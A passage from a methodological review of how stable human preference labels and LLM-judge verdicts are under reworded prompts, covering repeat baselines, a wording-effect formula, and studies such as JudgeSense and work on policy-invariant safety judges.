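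The pairs may not be equivalent either. One app prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps" without that reassurance. In a different pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues counted a stated wish to avoid the risks as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful. By the same rule, the two app prompts should get different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher made these decisions.

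The items were reworded but the question about harm stayed the same, so even perfectly equivalent pairs would not show whether rewording the question changes people's answers. Someone who rates two similar requests differently might still give the same answers whether asked if a request is "harmful" or "dangerous".

### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis they measured consistency differently, by grouping prompts into themes such as self-harm and calculating a ratio for each person and theme:

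inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

A ratio near 0 is supposed to indicate stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 weak or absent ones. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and the PluriHarms prompts were written to span eleven levels of harm. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a question about prevention to a request for methods. One person rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. Another rates them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, a variance of 14. If a random selection of either person's ratings has a variance of 800, their ratios are 1 and about 0.02. The first person therefore counts as inconsistent for distinguishing between the prompts, while the second counts as consistent after rating them all near the maximum.

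This could also explain why the consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that people with unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. The difference could equally arise because people who condemn a whole theme get both a high average and a low ratio.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the 18.6%.

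Dropping half the annotators at random would change some labels, especially in PluriHarms, whose creators aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three levels of harm. A random half would therefore be the right comparison. The result shows that majority labels on borderline prompts depend on who does the labelling, but not that removing the "inconsistent" annotators improves the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect on trained models is an open question.

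Annotators who are each consistent in their own answers may be judging different qualities. For example, one may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Interviewing them about how they understood the question would reveal this difference, but repeating the question would not.

### Inattention and noise

One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that their annotators were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that they vary with the framing and content of the item. This reply is only partly convincing, because passing a check shows only that someone was attentive at that moment, and attention is most likely to lapse on polite formulas, the largest group among the 44 identical repeats. Inattentive answers and non-attitudes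 are equally useless for validating a judge, but they need different remedies. Better pay or a slower pace may improve attention, but neither will give people a real preference about "Hello".

A stronger objection is that statistical models can already handle noisy labels, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data, but their main reply is that different problems need different treatment. A non-attitude should be discarded, a confusing question rewritten, and a constructed preference kept with caution. This is a good argument, because a single score of 50 looks the same in all three cases, and a model can't distinguish them without further evidence, such as a second answer from the same person. They also argue that standard noise models handle a bias towards permissiveness badly. This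 argument is weaker, because a model can adjust for annotators who generally give lower scores.

### Giving people and models the same altered instructions

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked people and five open models to rate how offensive comments were and to identify the emotion in short texts. They varied the instructions, for example by reversing the order of the labels, misspelling them, replacing them with synonyms or asking for a confidence score. Each person saw only one version of a task, and ten people answered for each combination of text and version. The models, which came from Meta, Mistral and the Falcon team and date from 2023 or 2024, gave 100 answers each.

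To compare the answers under two versions, the researchers used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. These are some of the distances from the original instructions:

| Change to the instructions | Task | People | Range across models | Significant for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction in the list of labels | Offensiveness | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 | No |
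| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 | Yes |
| Different number of labels | Offensiveness | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 | Yes |
| Misspelled labels | Emotion | 0.34 | 0.14–0.35 | Yes |
| Synonyms for the labels | Emotion | 0.44 | 0.35–0.48 | Yes |

People's average distance was 0.32, compared with 0.22 for the models, but this doesn't mean that people were more sensitive to wording. Two sets of only ten answers can differ noticeably by chance. Even changing a conjunction produced a distance of 0.31, which is probably close to what chance alone would give. Only the synonyms moved people's answers much further than that.

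The distance varied more from one altered instruction to another for models than for people, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.03. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because the researchers chose most of the altered instructions by how much they had affected the models, deliberately including the most and least disruptive. The gap might have been smaller if they had chosen instructions by their effect on people.

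Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. The distances generally support this, but reversing the labels still significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels significantly changed their emotion labels. Neither shuffling the emotion labels nor the typo in the offensiveness task had a significant effect. The researchers ran 18 such tests, so one of the eight significant results could easily be due to chance. The two strongest results both came from changing the set of labels, which also changed every model's answers. Some of that change is unavoidable, since people can't spread their answers over five labels in the same way as over four.

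People's and models' answers tended to be closer when both got the same version of the instructions, although the difference was often small. When Llama 3.3 70B was given a different number of offensiveness labels, its distance from people was 0.59 if they had the same labels and between 0.60 and 0.64 if they had another version. A judge should therefore get the same question as the people whose labels are used to check it.

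### What to collect

Most preference datasets can't show whether their labels are stable, because they rarely include a second answer from the same person to the same item. Someone collecting new labels can fix this fairly cheaply by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate individual reliability. If each annotator rates 2,000 items, repeating 5% adds 5% to the cost. For small jobs, where each person rates perhaps 20 texts, it makes more sense to pool everyone's repeats and estimate one repeat baseline for the whole task.

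The second thing to collect is answers to more than one wording of the question. Survey researchers since Rugg's experiment on "forbid" and "allow" have randomly assigned each person to one wording, so that no one tries to match an earlier answer. The groups will differ by chance, so they need to be large or judge many items. If people are evenly divided about a reply, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 44 percentage points with 10 people in each group and about 14 points with 100.

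A split sample also helps show whether two evaluator prompts ask the same question. If the rewording changes both people's answers and the judge's, it may well have changed the question. If it changes only the judge's answers, the judge is more probably at fault. If it changes only people's answers, the judge may be missing a distinction that people notice. This evidence isn't conclusive, since people and judges can share a bias, but it is better than the prompt writer's opinion that the two versions mean the same thing.

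People also need a way to say that they have no preference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Without a tie option, some of those ties would have become arbitrary choices. The drawback is that people use the option very differently. In the study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator never called a tie and another did so for 25.7% of pairs, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. "About equally good" and "I can't judge" should be separate options, since only the first is a judgement about the texts. A follow-up question about which way the person leans would capture weak preferences.

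The dataset needs to include the exact instructions and everything else people saw on the screen, such as the examples and the labels in their original order. For a slider, this includes where it started and whether leaving it untouched counted as an answer. Each answer also needs a timestamp, because repeating a question after ten seconds is a much weaker test of consistency than repeating it after a week.

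## Testing whether a verdict survives rewording

Repeating items and varying their wording help show whether people's labels are stable, and can do the same for an AI judge's verdicts. The test is easier to run on a judge because it can answer every item under every wording, with no memory of its earlier answers if each is a separate call. The auditor first writes the rewordings and checks that they mean the same thing, then sends the identical prompt again, because some verdicts change even when the wording doesn't.

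### Do the wordings ask the same question?

If a rewording changes the question, a judge may be right to change its verdict, but the test will still count that change as instability. Three recent studies tried different ways to prevent this.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote five wordings for each of four tasks and audited all ten possible pairs per task against structural rules. Both wordings in a pair must ask for the same set of answers, such as yes and no, and a yes must mean the same thing in each. Both must name the quality being judged, and they can't be nearly identical.

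A program can apply these rules to thousands of pairs, but the rules don't test whether two wordings mean the same thing. For choosing between two replies, one prompt uses the word "better", another "of higher quality" and another "stronger". Someone could reasonably find a blunt reply stronger and a tactful one better. Neither people nor models rated whether the wordings in each pair were equivalent, so Bellibatlu and colleagues state equivalence as an assumption.

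Subasic and colleagues measured similarity instead. They had a language model write four paraphrases of each original prompt, and an embedding model gave the resulting pairs an average similarity of 0.93. Three other language models rated the pairs 79% to 84% similar on average. These scores are weak evidence of equivalence, because texts about the same thing tend to get similar embeddings even when they differ in a word that changes the meaning. For example, "Is this reply harmful?" and "Is this reply harmless?" would probably score very high.

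The human check was more relevant. Three annotators rated how far the two prompts in each pair required the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78, but this shows only that they gave similar ratings, and a rating of 76 still means they saw some difference between the prompts. The average also doesn't show whether most pairs were close to 76, or whether some matched perfectly and others required different tasks.

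Some of the paraphrases probably changed the question. Among other things, Subasic and colleagues varied the judge's role ("You are an expert evaluator") and the labels on the scale. Both can change the standard a judge applies.

People may also apply two instructions differently after agreeing that they mean the same thing. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier annotation project in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the task was unchanged. Subasic's team therefore hired ten people to score texts using the reworded prompts, never giving anyone the same text under two wordings in a row. Agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. That figure reflects differences between people as well as between wordings, so it isn't directly comparable with one judge's agreement with itself.

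Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, set the strictest standard. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and decide whether the agent acted safely. Three annotators compared each rewritten policy with the original on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Force | How binding the rule is ("must not" or "should avoid") |
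| Scope | Which behaviour the rule covers |
| Exceptions | Which exceptions apply, and when |
| Burden of proof | Who has to justify the action |
| Default | The verdict when the evidence is unclear |
| Threshold | How serious a risk has to be to count as unsafe |

A rewrite passed only if all three annotators judged that it preserved all six dimensions. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed. The researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

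The annotators also rated rewrites that were meant to change the policy, for instance by weakening "must not" to "should avoid". They rated 30% of these as preserving all six dimensions, which Weng and colleagues present as a 70% success rate for the alterations. Either the model that wrote the rewrites often failed to make the intended change, or the annotators often missed it. If they missed it, they may also have missed changes in some of the 97%, which would make the certificates less reliable.

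The paper's own examples show how easily rewording can change a rule's meaning. The original rule is that an agent "must not share private information without verified authorization". The synonym version forbids disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". But a home address can be private without being confidential, and a manager can authorise a disclosure that the person concerned never consented to. Another version puts the exception first and says that sharing is "acceptable" once someone has verified the authorisation. The original only forbade sharing without verified authorisation, so a judge could still object to an authorised disclosure for some other reason.

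An auditor can combine these methods with fairly little effort by using structural rules to catch mechanical faults, then having annotators check the remaining pairs for changes of meaning. Adding some pairs whose meaning was deliberately changed, without telling the annotators which ones, lets the auditor estimate how many changes they miss.

### A test that counted correct answers as flips

Bellibatlu and colleagues adopted their rule about what yes means after a mistake in the first version of *JudgeSense*. Most of that version's wordings for factual accuracy asked whether a statement was correct, but one asked whether it contained errors. A judge that answered both questions correctly would say yes to one and no to the other, and the benchmark counted this as a flip. They have since withdrawn that version's data.

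Eight of the nine judges appeared to flip on 37% of the pairs, but only because the researchers had not yet recoded the reversed answers. After recoding, those eight agreed with themselves every time. The ninth, Mistral 7B, had the highest agreement before the correction (0.71, compared with 0.63 for the others) and the lowest afterwards (0.88, compared with 1.00). It had apparently looked more consistent because it sometimes failed to reverse its answer when it should have.

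The researchers had used GPT-4o-mini to check whether the pairs were equivalent. It rejected six of the 125 factual pairs but missed the reversed wording in many others. The fault became apparent because judges from different developers had almost the same flip rate. A result that hardly varies between judges probably reflects the test rather than the judges.

Another fault in the comparisons of two texts was that the right answer seems always to have come first. All nine judges answered A on every pair of search results, and eight did so on every pair of chatbot replies. Their agreement across wordings was therefore a perfect 1, but a judge that ignored the texts and always answered A would get the same score. At the time, the researchers couldn't tell whether the judges favoured the first position or the better text was always there. The rebuilt benchmark shows each pair in both orders,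 and its typical judge answers A about half the time, which suggests the second explanation.

Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new faults that none of the researchers' checks at the time caught. They found some only after releasing the data. In one case, the wordings rotated in step with the items, which alternated between true and false statements, so an item's pair of wordings revealed the right answer. The researchers fixed this by assigning wordings at random within the true statements and within the false ones.

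Bellibatlu and colleagues found such faults by checking how well simple rules that ignore what the texts mean would score. In the finished benchmark, always answering A is right 50% of the time, and always choosing the longer text is right 48% of the time for search results and 51% for chatbot replies. An auditor can run the same check on a new test before sending anything to a judge.

### Sending the identical prompt again

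Repeat runs are necessary even at temperature 0. In Weng and colleagues' main experiment, two runs of an identical prompt at that setting gave different verdicts between 0.7% and 6.8% of the time, depending on the judge. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, at 6.8%. It changed roughly 7% to 9% of its verdicts after an equivalent rewrite, so without the repeat baseline it would have looked like the least stable of the four judges.

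The auditor should collect the repeats at the same time as the rewording test, using the same items and settings. When Weng and colleagues ran their repeats again later, disagreement rose from 1.1% to 4.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and fell from 5.0% to 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They note that the providers may have changed the models in between. An auditor who compared new rewordings with old repeats could mistake such a change for a wording effect.

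A few repeats are enough to estimate a judge's average consistency. Three runs give three pairs of verdicts to compare, and six give fifteen. In Weng and colleagues' study, moving from three runs to six changed the estimated rate of disagreement by at most 0.4 percentage points. But three runs are too few to show that the verdict on an individual item is stable. A judge with an 80% chance of answering yes gives the same answer in all three runs 52% of the time, and in all six runs 26% of the time.

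The auditor also has to decide how to count responses that contain no verdict, such as refusals. If a refusal counts as a third kind of answer, a judge that refuses everything gets perfect agreement. Leaving refusals out limits the comparison to items the judge answered under both wordings, which hides any refusals the rewording caused.

Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refusals out of the main figure but calculate the range of results that the missing verdicts could have produced. They count unreadable answers as disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the requests to compare medical texts, so its agreement across wordings could have been anywhere from 0.49 to 0.75. Gemini 3 Flash often returned unreadable output. Weng and colleagues estimate its rate of flips caused by equivalent rewrites at 7.6% if they drop those cases and 26.6% if they count each one as a flip. When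 the range is that wide, the auditor should fix the output format before drawing conclusions about wording.

### Calculating the wording effect

With both sets of answers, the auditor can calculate the wording effect:

wording effect = agreement across wordings − agreement on repeats

Bellibatlu and colleagues measure the wording effect as the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict across two wordings, minus the share on which it does so when the same prompt is repeated. If those shares are 85% and 95%, the wording effect is −0.10.

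Suppose that, for one item, a judge picks option *k* with probability pₖ under wording A and qₖ under wording B, and that separate runs are independent. The chance that one run of each wording picks option *k* is pₖqₖ. Adding up the options gives

agreement across wordings = Σ pₖqₖ

Two runs of wording A agree with probability Σ pₖ², and two runs of wording B agree with probability Σ qₖ². Averaging these gives

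agreement on repeats = ½ Σ (pₖ² + qₖ²)

Since (pₖ − qₖ)² = pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ², subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves

expected wording effect = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The expected effect is zero when the two wordings produce the same probabilities and negative when they don't. The auditor averages the expected effect over the items to get a value for the whole test.

For example, a judge might have a 0.9 chance of answering yes under wording A and a 0.7 chance under wording B:

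| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across wordings | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Agreement on repeats of A | 0.9² + 0.1² | 0.82 |
| Agreement on repeats of B | 0.7² + 0.3² | 0.58 |
| Average agreement on repeats | (0.82 + 0.58) / 2 | 0.70 |
| Wording effect | 0.66 − 0.70 | −0.04 |

The wording effect is only −0.04, although the chance of a yes has fallen by 20 percentage points.

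A deterministic judge always gives the same verdict to the same prompt, so its probabilities are all 0 or 1. The formula therefore gives −1 for an item that flips and 0 for an item that doesn't, and the size of the wording effect is the share of items that flip. If 20 of 100 items flip, the effect is −0.20.

The formula holds only if the repeats cover both wordings. Weng and colleagues repeated only the original policy, and subtracted the disagreement among those repeats from the share of verdicts that flipped after a rewrite. In the example above, 34% of verdicts differ between the two wordings. Repeats of A disagree 18% of the time, so treating A as the original leaves 16 points of extra flips. Repeats of B disagree 42% of the time, so treating B as the original gives −8 points, which would mean the verdicts are more than perfectly stable. The same two prompts therefore appear sensitive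 to rewording only if the auditor wrote A first.

Negative results can also arise from comparing a single verdict with a majority. Weng and colleagues define an item's "anchor verdict" as the majority of its three repeats. Suppose a judge answers yes 90% of the time under both wordings, so the wording has no effect. A single run of the reworded prompt will differ from the majority of three original runs about 12% of the time, while two single runs will differ 18% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives −6 points. If the researchers compared their rewrites with the anchor verdicts, their estimates of the effect of rewording will tend to be too low, so their positive results are more secure than their null ones.

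The formula also implies that a test for "no effect at all" has little value. Two wordings will almost never produce exactly the same probabilities on every item, so with enough data the test will nearly always find an effect. The auditor should instead test whether the effect is large enough to matter, and decide how large that is before looking at the results. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they chose their threshold of 0.02 after seeing their first judge's results. Weng and colleagues set a threshold of five percentage points of extra flips in advance.

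### Why a noisy judge can look stable

A judge that answers yes or no at random agrees with itself half the time, whether the prompt is repeated or reworded, so its wording effect is 0, the best possible result.

Less extreme noise also hides the effect of wording, because the formula squares the change in probability. Suppose a deterministic judge and a noisy judge each score 100 items. A rewording changes 20 of the deterministic judge's verdicts from yes to no, and lowers the noisy judge's chance of a yes from 0.9 to 0.7 on every item. Both lose 20 yeses on average, but the wording effect is −0.20 for the deterministic judge and −0.04 for the noisy one. The deterministic judge reaches the 0.02 threshold with two flips in 100, while the noisy one needs a shift of about 14 percentage points on every item.

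The software around the judge can add noise, as can the model itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared less sensitive to wording when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran it through an agent harness, which sent it items in batches of 50, than when they called the model directly. Its agreement across wordings was lower in the harness, but its agreement on repeats of the same wording had dropped even more.

For this reason, the auditor should check agreement on repeats first. Bellibatlu and colleagues report the wording effect for every combination of judge and task, but don't interpret it when agreement on repeats is below 0.90. In those cases, a small effect is weak evidence that the judge is stable.

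With a noisy judge, the auditor can instead run each wording many times and compare the share of yes answers. This shows the 20-point fall directly, but it can also show differences where none exist. If a judge has an 80% chance of answering yes under both wordings, and the auditor runs each wording ten times per item, the two shares will typically differ by about 14 points through chance alone. Averaging the signed changes across items cancels most of this error, but averaging their absolute sizes does not.

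### How much independent evidence there is

Suppose an auditor tests 100 items with ten pairs of wordings. The verdicts on ten borderline items flip under every pair and the verdicts on the other 90 never flip, so the flip rate is 10%. Because each item gives the same result under every pair, the nine extra comparisons per item add no information. The 95% margin of error should therefore be based on 100 items, which makes it about 6 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 comparisons as independent would give a margin of about 2 points, which is too small.

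Auditors commonly estimate this margin with a *bootstrap*. A program draws 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. Each time it draws an item, it must include all of that item's verdicts, across every wording and repeat, because drawing verdicts one by one would make the result look more certain than it is. This method can't estimate the margin from Camuffo and colleagues' 100 runs, because they all used the same item.

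Items may also be related to one another. The 250 comparisons of search results in *JudgeSense* come from only 50 search topics, and its 250 fact-checking statements come from 125 questions, with one true and one false statement per question. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also resampled whole topics and questions, which barely widened the margins of error. Their first attempt at this check went wrong for two of the four tasks because the program inferred the groups from the items' names and treated every item as its own group.

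Judges from the same developer aren't independent evidence. They may share training data and methods, so a wording that affects one is likely to affect the others. Seven of the 25 judges in *JudgeSense* come from Alibaba, including three sizes of the same Qwen3 model. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by developer, they found that treating them as independent had made the results look 1.4 to 1.6 times more precise than they were. For two of the four tasks, the grouped results no longer supported an effect larger than 0.02.

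Testing only judges from the same developer can mislead. In an intermediate version of the benchmark, the researchers used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the choice of task affected stability more than the choice of judge. They withdrew this claim after testing 25 judges from eight developers, because the differences between judges were then about as large as those between tasks. The first three judges had given similar results because they were similar models.

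Resampling items or grouping judges doesn't account for the choice of wordings. A test with five wordings measures sensitivity to those five, and a different set could give a larger or smaller effect.

### Gross flips and net change

The number of flips doesn't determine how far a judge's overall score moves. *Gross flips* are all the verdicts that changed, while *net change* is the difference between those that changed one way and those that changed the other. Ten flips in 100 can have any of these results:

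| Yes to no | No to yes | Gross flips | Change in the "yes" rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | −10 points |
| 7 | 3 | 10% | −4 points |
| 5 | 5 | 10% | None |

If flips were equally likely in both directions, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 tests, so the first row is good evidence that the rewording moved the threshold for a yes. A split at least as uneven as seven to three would happen about a third of the time, so the second row is hardly evidence of a shift.

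When the auditor compares single runs of an identical prompt, random error flips about as many verdicts in one direction as in the other. These flips add to the gross count but, on average, cancel out in the net change. The auditor therefore has to subtract the flips found between identical runs from the gross count, but only needs to give a margin of error for the net change.

The earlier example of a noisy judge shows why both are necessary. When its chance of a yes falls from 0.9 to 0.7 on each of 100 items, we expect 27 verdicts to change from yes to no and 7 from no to yes, for 34 gross flips. Repetition alone would produce 30, so the wording adds only 4, yet the "yes" rate falls by 20 points. An auditor who reported only the wording effect of −0.04 would miss a change large enough to decide many comparisons between models.

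When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as a version number to a safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 21 of 200 records, 16 times from safe to unsafe and 5 times the other way. The gross flip rate was 10.5%, and the share of records judged unsafe rose by 5.5 points. Noise could explain much of the gross rate, since the judge's verdicts differed on 6.8% of repeats, but it is less likely to explain the imbalance.

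If the judge is comparing two chatbots, the auditor needs the net change in pass rate for each one. A rewording that lowers both pass rates by ten points leaves the gap between them unchanged. But if it lowers only the leading chatbot's pass rate by ten points, a chatbot that was eight points ahead ends up two points behind, even though the replies are the same.

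## What rewording tests have found

Two large studies from 2026 reworded evaluator prompts and counted how many verdicts changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording lowered judges' agreement by 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Subasic and colleagues found that kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.40, though they also give a figure of 0.24 in the text. *Flaw or Artifact?*, a 2025 paper, argues that poor scoring caused much of the sensitivity to wording that researchers had found in language models. The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

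### Twenty-five judges on four tasks

The rebuilt *JudgeSense* benchmark has 880 items with human labels. Judges decide whether a statement is true, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choose the better of two chatbot replies, or choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from eight developers and calculated each judge's wording effect on each task. The averages below leave out any judge whose repeats agreed less than 90% of the time on that task:

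| Task | Judges included | Average wording effect | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Truth of a statement | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Better reply | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| More relevant passage | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

Rewording therefore changed the coherence score of about 18 summaries in 100, and the verdict on about 6 statements in 100, beyond the changes that repetition alone would cause. It also lowered agreement on the other two tasks, but once the researchers grouped the judges by developer, they couldn't show that those losses were larger than 0.02, the smallest effect they consider meaningful in practice. The result for choosing between replies fell just short of showing this. With a threshold of 0.05, they could have shown a larger loss only for coherence.

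The wordings were very similar. One coherence prompt begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", and another begins "Score this text's coherence", with the same labels for 1 and 5. None of the five coherence prompts defines coherence or describes a score of 2, 3 or 4, so the judge has to decide for itself what most of the scores mean. A fuller rubric might reduce the effect of rewording, but *JudgeSense* doesn't test this.

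The wording effect on coherence ranged from −0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to −0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 16 judges with usable results on every task, 14 lost the most agreement on coherence. Results for individual judges are less informative on the other tasks. For example, 13 of the 24 effects on relevance were too small for the test to detect reliably.

### How much of the coherence effect comes from the scale

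A judge with five possible scores has more ways to be inconsistent than a judge with two. To see how much this mattered, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and scores of 1 to 3 into "low". The average coherence effect shrank by 59%, from −0.181 to −0.074. It had been about three times as large as the effect on factual accuracy, and after the merge it was about 1.3 times as large.

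The 59% depends on where the researchers divided the scale. After merging, a change from 3 to 4 still counts as a flip, but a change from 4 to 5 doesn't. The judges also chose from five scores, so the result doesn't show how they would have answered a yes/no question about coherence. The 59% does fit with other evidence that most of the changes were small. The median judge scored 0.82 on a weighted version of kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

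A two-option task can also make a judge look more stable than it is. Suppose rewording lowers the probability a judge assigns to "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60. At temperature 0, the judge normally gives its most probable answer, so the test records "yes" both times. On a five-point scale, a similar shift might well have changed the score. The small effects on relevance and preference may therefore mean that the judges were stable, or that a two-option task couldn't detect their instability.

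A judge's verdict can also stay the same because the question has little influence on it. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Korean support dialogues, describes an experiment by Bagaria and colleagues in which judges often kept their verdict when the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion. Simple cues in the texts could produce such verdicts. Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, using models that read only the surface form of the replies. The preference items in *JudgeSense* come from the same votes, though choosing by length alone doesn't work on them.

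### Larger models and agent harnesses

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that parameter count did not predict stability within Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their results support this for the wording effect, but not for agreement as a whole. The table gives each model's agreement across wordings, with the wording effect in brackets where repeats were consistent enough to interpret it:

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
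|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.852 (−0.060) | 0.888 (−0.042) | 0.952 (−0.044) |
| Coherence | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.704 (−0.272) |
| Relevance | 0.870 (−0.032) | 0.932 (−0.004) | 0.952 (−0.036) |
| Preference | 0.769 | 0.869 (−0.050) | 0.954 (−0.027) |

Agreement across wordings rose with model size on all four tasks. The larger models were more consistent when the same prompt was repeated and returned fewer unreadable answers, so their verdicts changed less overall, but rewording itself did not consistently affect them less. Total agreement is the relevant measure for a developer who plans to send each prompt once, and the largest of the three models scored highest on it. All three models came from one family, which is too narrow a sample to tell whether this holds more generally.

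Claude Haiku 4.5 looked less sensitive to wording in an agent harness only because its answers to repeats of the same prompt became less consistent. On coherence, agreement on repeats fell from 0.998 with direct calls to 0.684 in the harness, while agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The wording effect, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. Across the four tasks, it shrank by 40% to 86%. If the researchers had applied their 90% rule to the harness, only the result for factual accuracy would have been usable. Developers should therefore test a judge in the software that will run it.

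The 25 judges include no OpenAI models, and every prompt is in English. Translation could matter a good deal. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* reports that in 2026 Mahmood and colleagues translated a judge's prompt into five languages and found that the ranking of judges changed with the language.

### Five wordings and two figures for kappa

Subasic and colleagues used 12 datasets and five models: GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and a Qwen3 model. They wrote five wordings of each evaluator prompt and calculated kappa across them. When they instead ran an identical prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. Across wordings it averaged 0.40, but it varied by task:

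| What the judge assessed | Possible answers | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence supports an answer | 1 to 5 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is correct | 1 to 5 | 0.47 |
| Whether a reply is interesting | Yes or no | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is specific | Yes or no | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply matches a reference in content | 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | Yes or no | 0.31 |
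| Overall quality of a reply | 1 to 10 | 0.28 |
| Whether a reply is of good quality | Yes or no | 0.26 |

The averages don't show how widely results varied between models and tasks. GPT-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.85 when judging whether answers were correct, but only 0.15 when judging whether replies were interesting. Rewording hardly affected Kimi-K2.5 when it judged whether evidence supported an answer, where its kappa was 0.90.

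In the text, the researchers describe a collapse from 0.89 to 0.24. The lower figure lies between the ones they give there for yes/no tasks (0.214) and for the rest (0.28). In the table above, however, the yes/no tasks average 0.34 and the others 0.46, so the researchers must have calculated the two sets of figures differently.

The figures in the text may pool the verdicts of all five models, which would add disagreement between models to disagreement between wordings. Two other results in the text also suggest this: verdicts were identical on only 32% of yes/no items, yet the original prompt's verdict matched the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. Both could hardly be true of five wordings given to one model, but they could be if the 32% counted only items on which all five models agreed as well. In that case, 0.24 is not comparable with 0.89, which describes repeated runs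 of single models. The table's 0.40 is the better estimate of the effect of rewording.

The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the human and model figures may be on different scales. Subasic and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 for human annotators and conclude that AI judges vary more than people do. They describe the human figures, but not the models', as "normalized to 0–1". Kappa can be negative, and the usual way to rescale it from −1 to 1 onto a 0–1 scale is to add 1 and divide by 2. If the researchers did this, the human kappa was 0.60 before rescaling, and the gap between people and models is 0.20 instead of 0.40.

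They may have, because kappa normally can't be higher than the raw agreement it comes from, yet the human annotators' raw agreement was 0.78. This isn't proof, because the 0.78 may count only items on which every annotator agreed. Even at 0.60, people would look more consistent than the judges.

### Paraphrases that changed the criterion

Some of the low kappas probably arise because the paraphrases change the question. For overall quality, Subasic and colleagues used a prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One paraphrase lists coherence and informativeness instead, another accuracy and completeness, and a third clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. An accurate but muddled reply should score higher when the criteria include accuracy than when they include clarity, so a good judge would change some of its scores. Kappa was only 0.28 on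 this task. It was 0.69 for the prompts about supporting evidence, which all ask whether the evidence states or implies the information in the answer.

Subasic and colleagues found that more similar prompts did not produce more similar verdicts, which they interpret as a sign that judges respond to superficial features of wording. But their embedding model gave nearly all the prompts similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.95, and scores that vary so little had little chance of predicting how similar the verdicts would be.

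None of the prompt features tested, such as the role given to the judge, the layout of the criteria or the length, consistently made different models agree more. No single wording gave the best agreement with human scores on every dataset. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by copying a style of prompt that worked well elsewhere.

### When rewording changes which model wins

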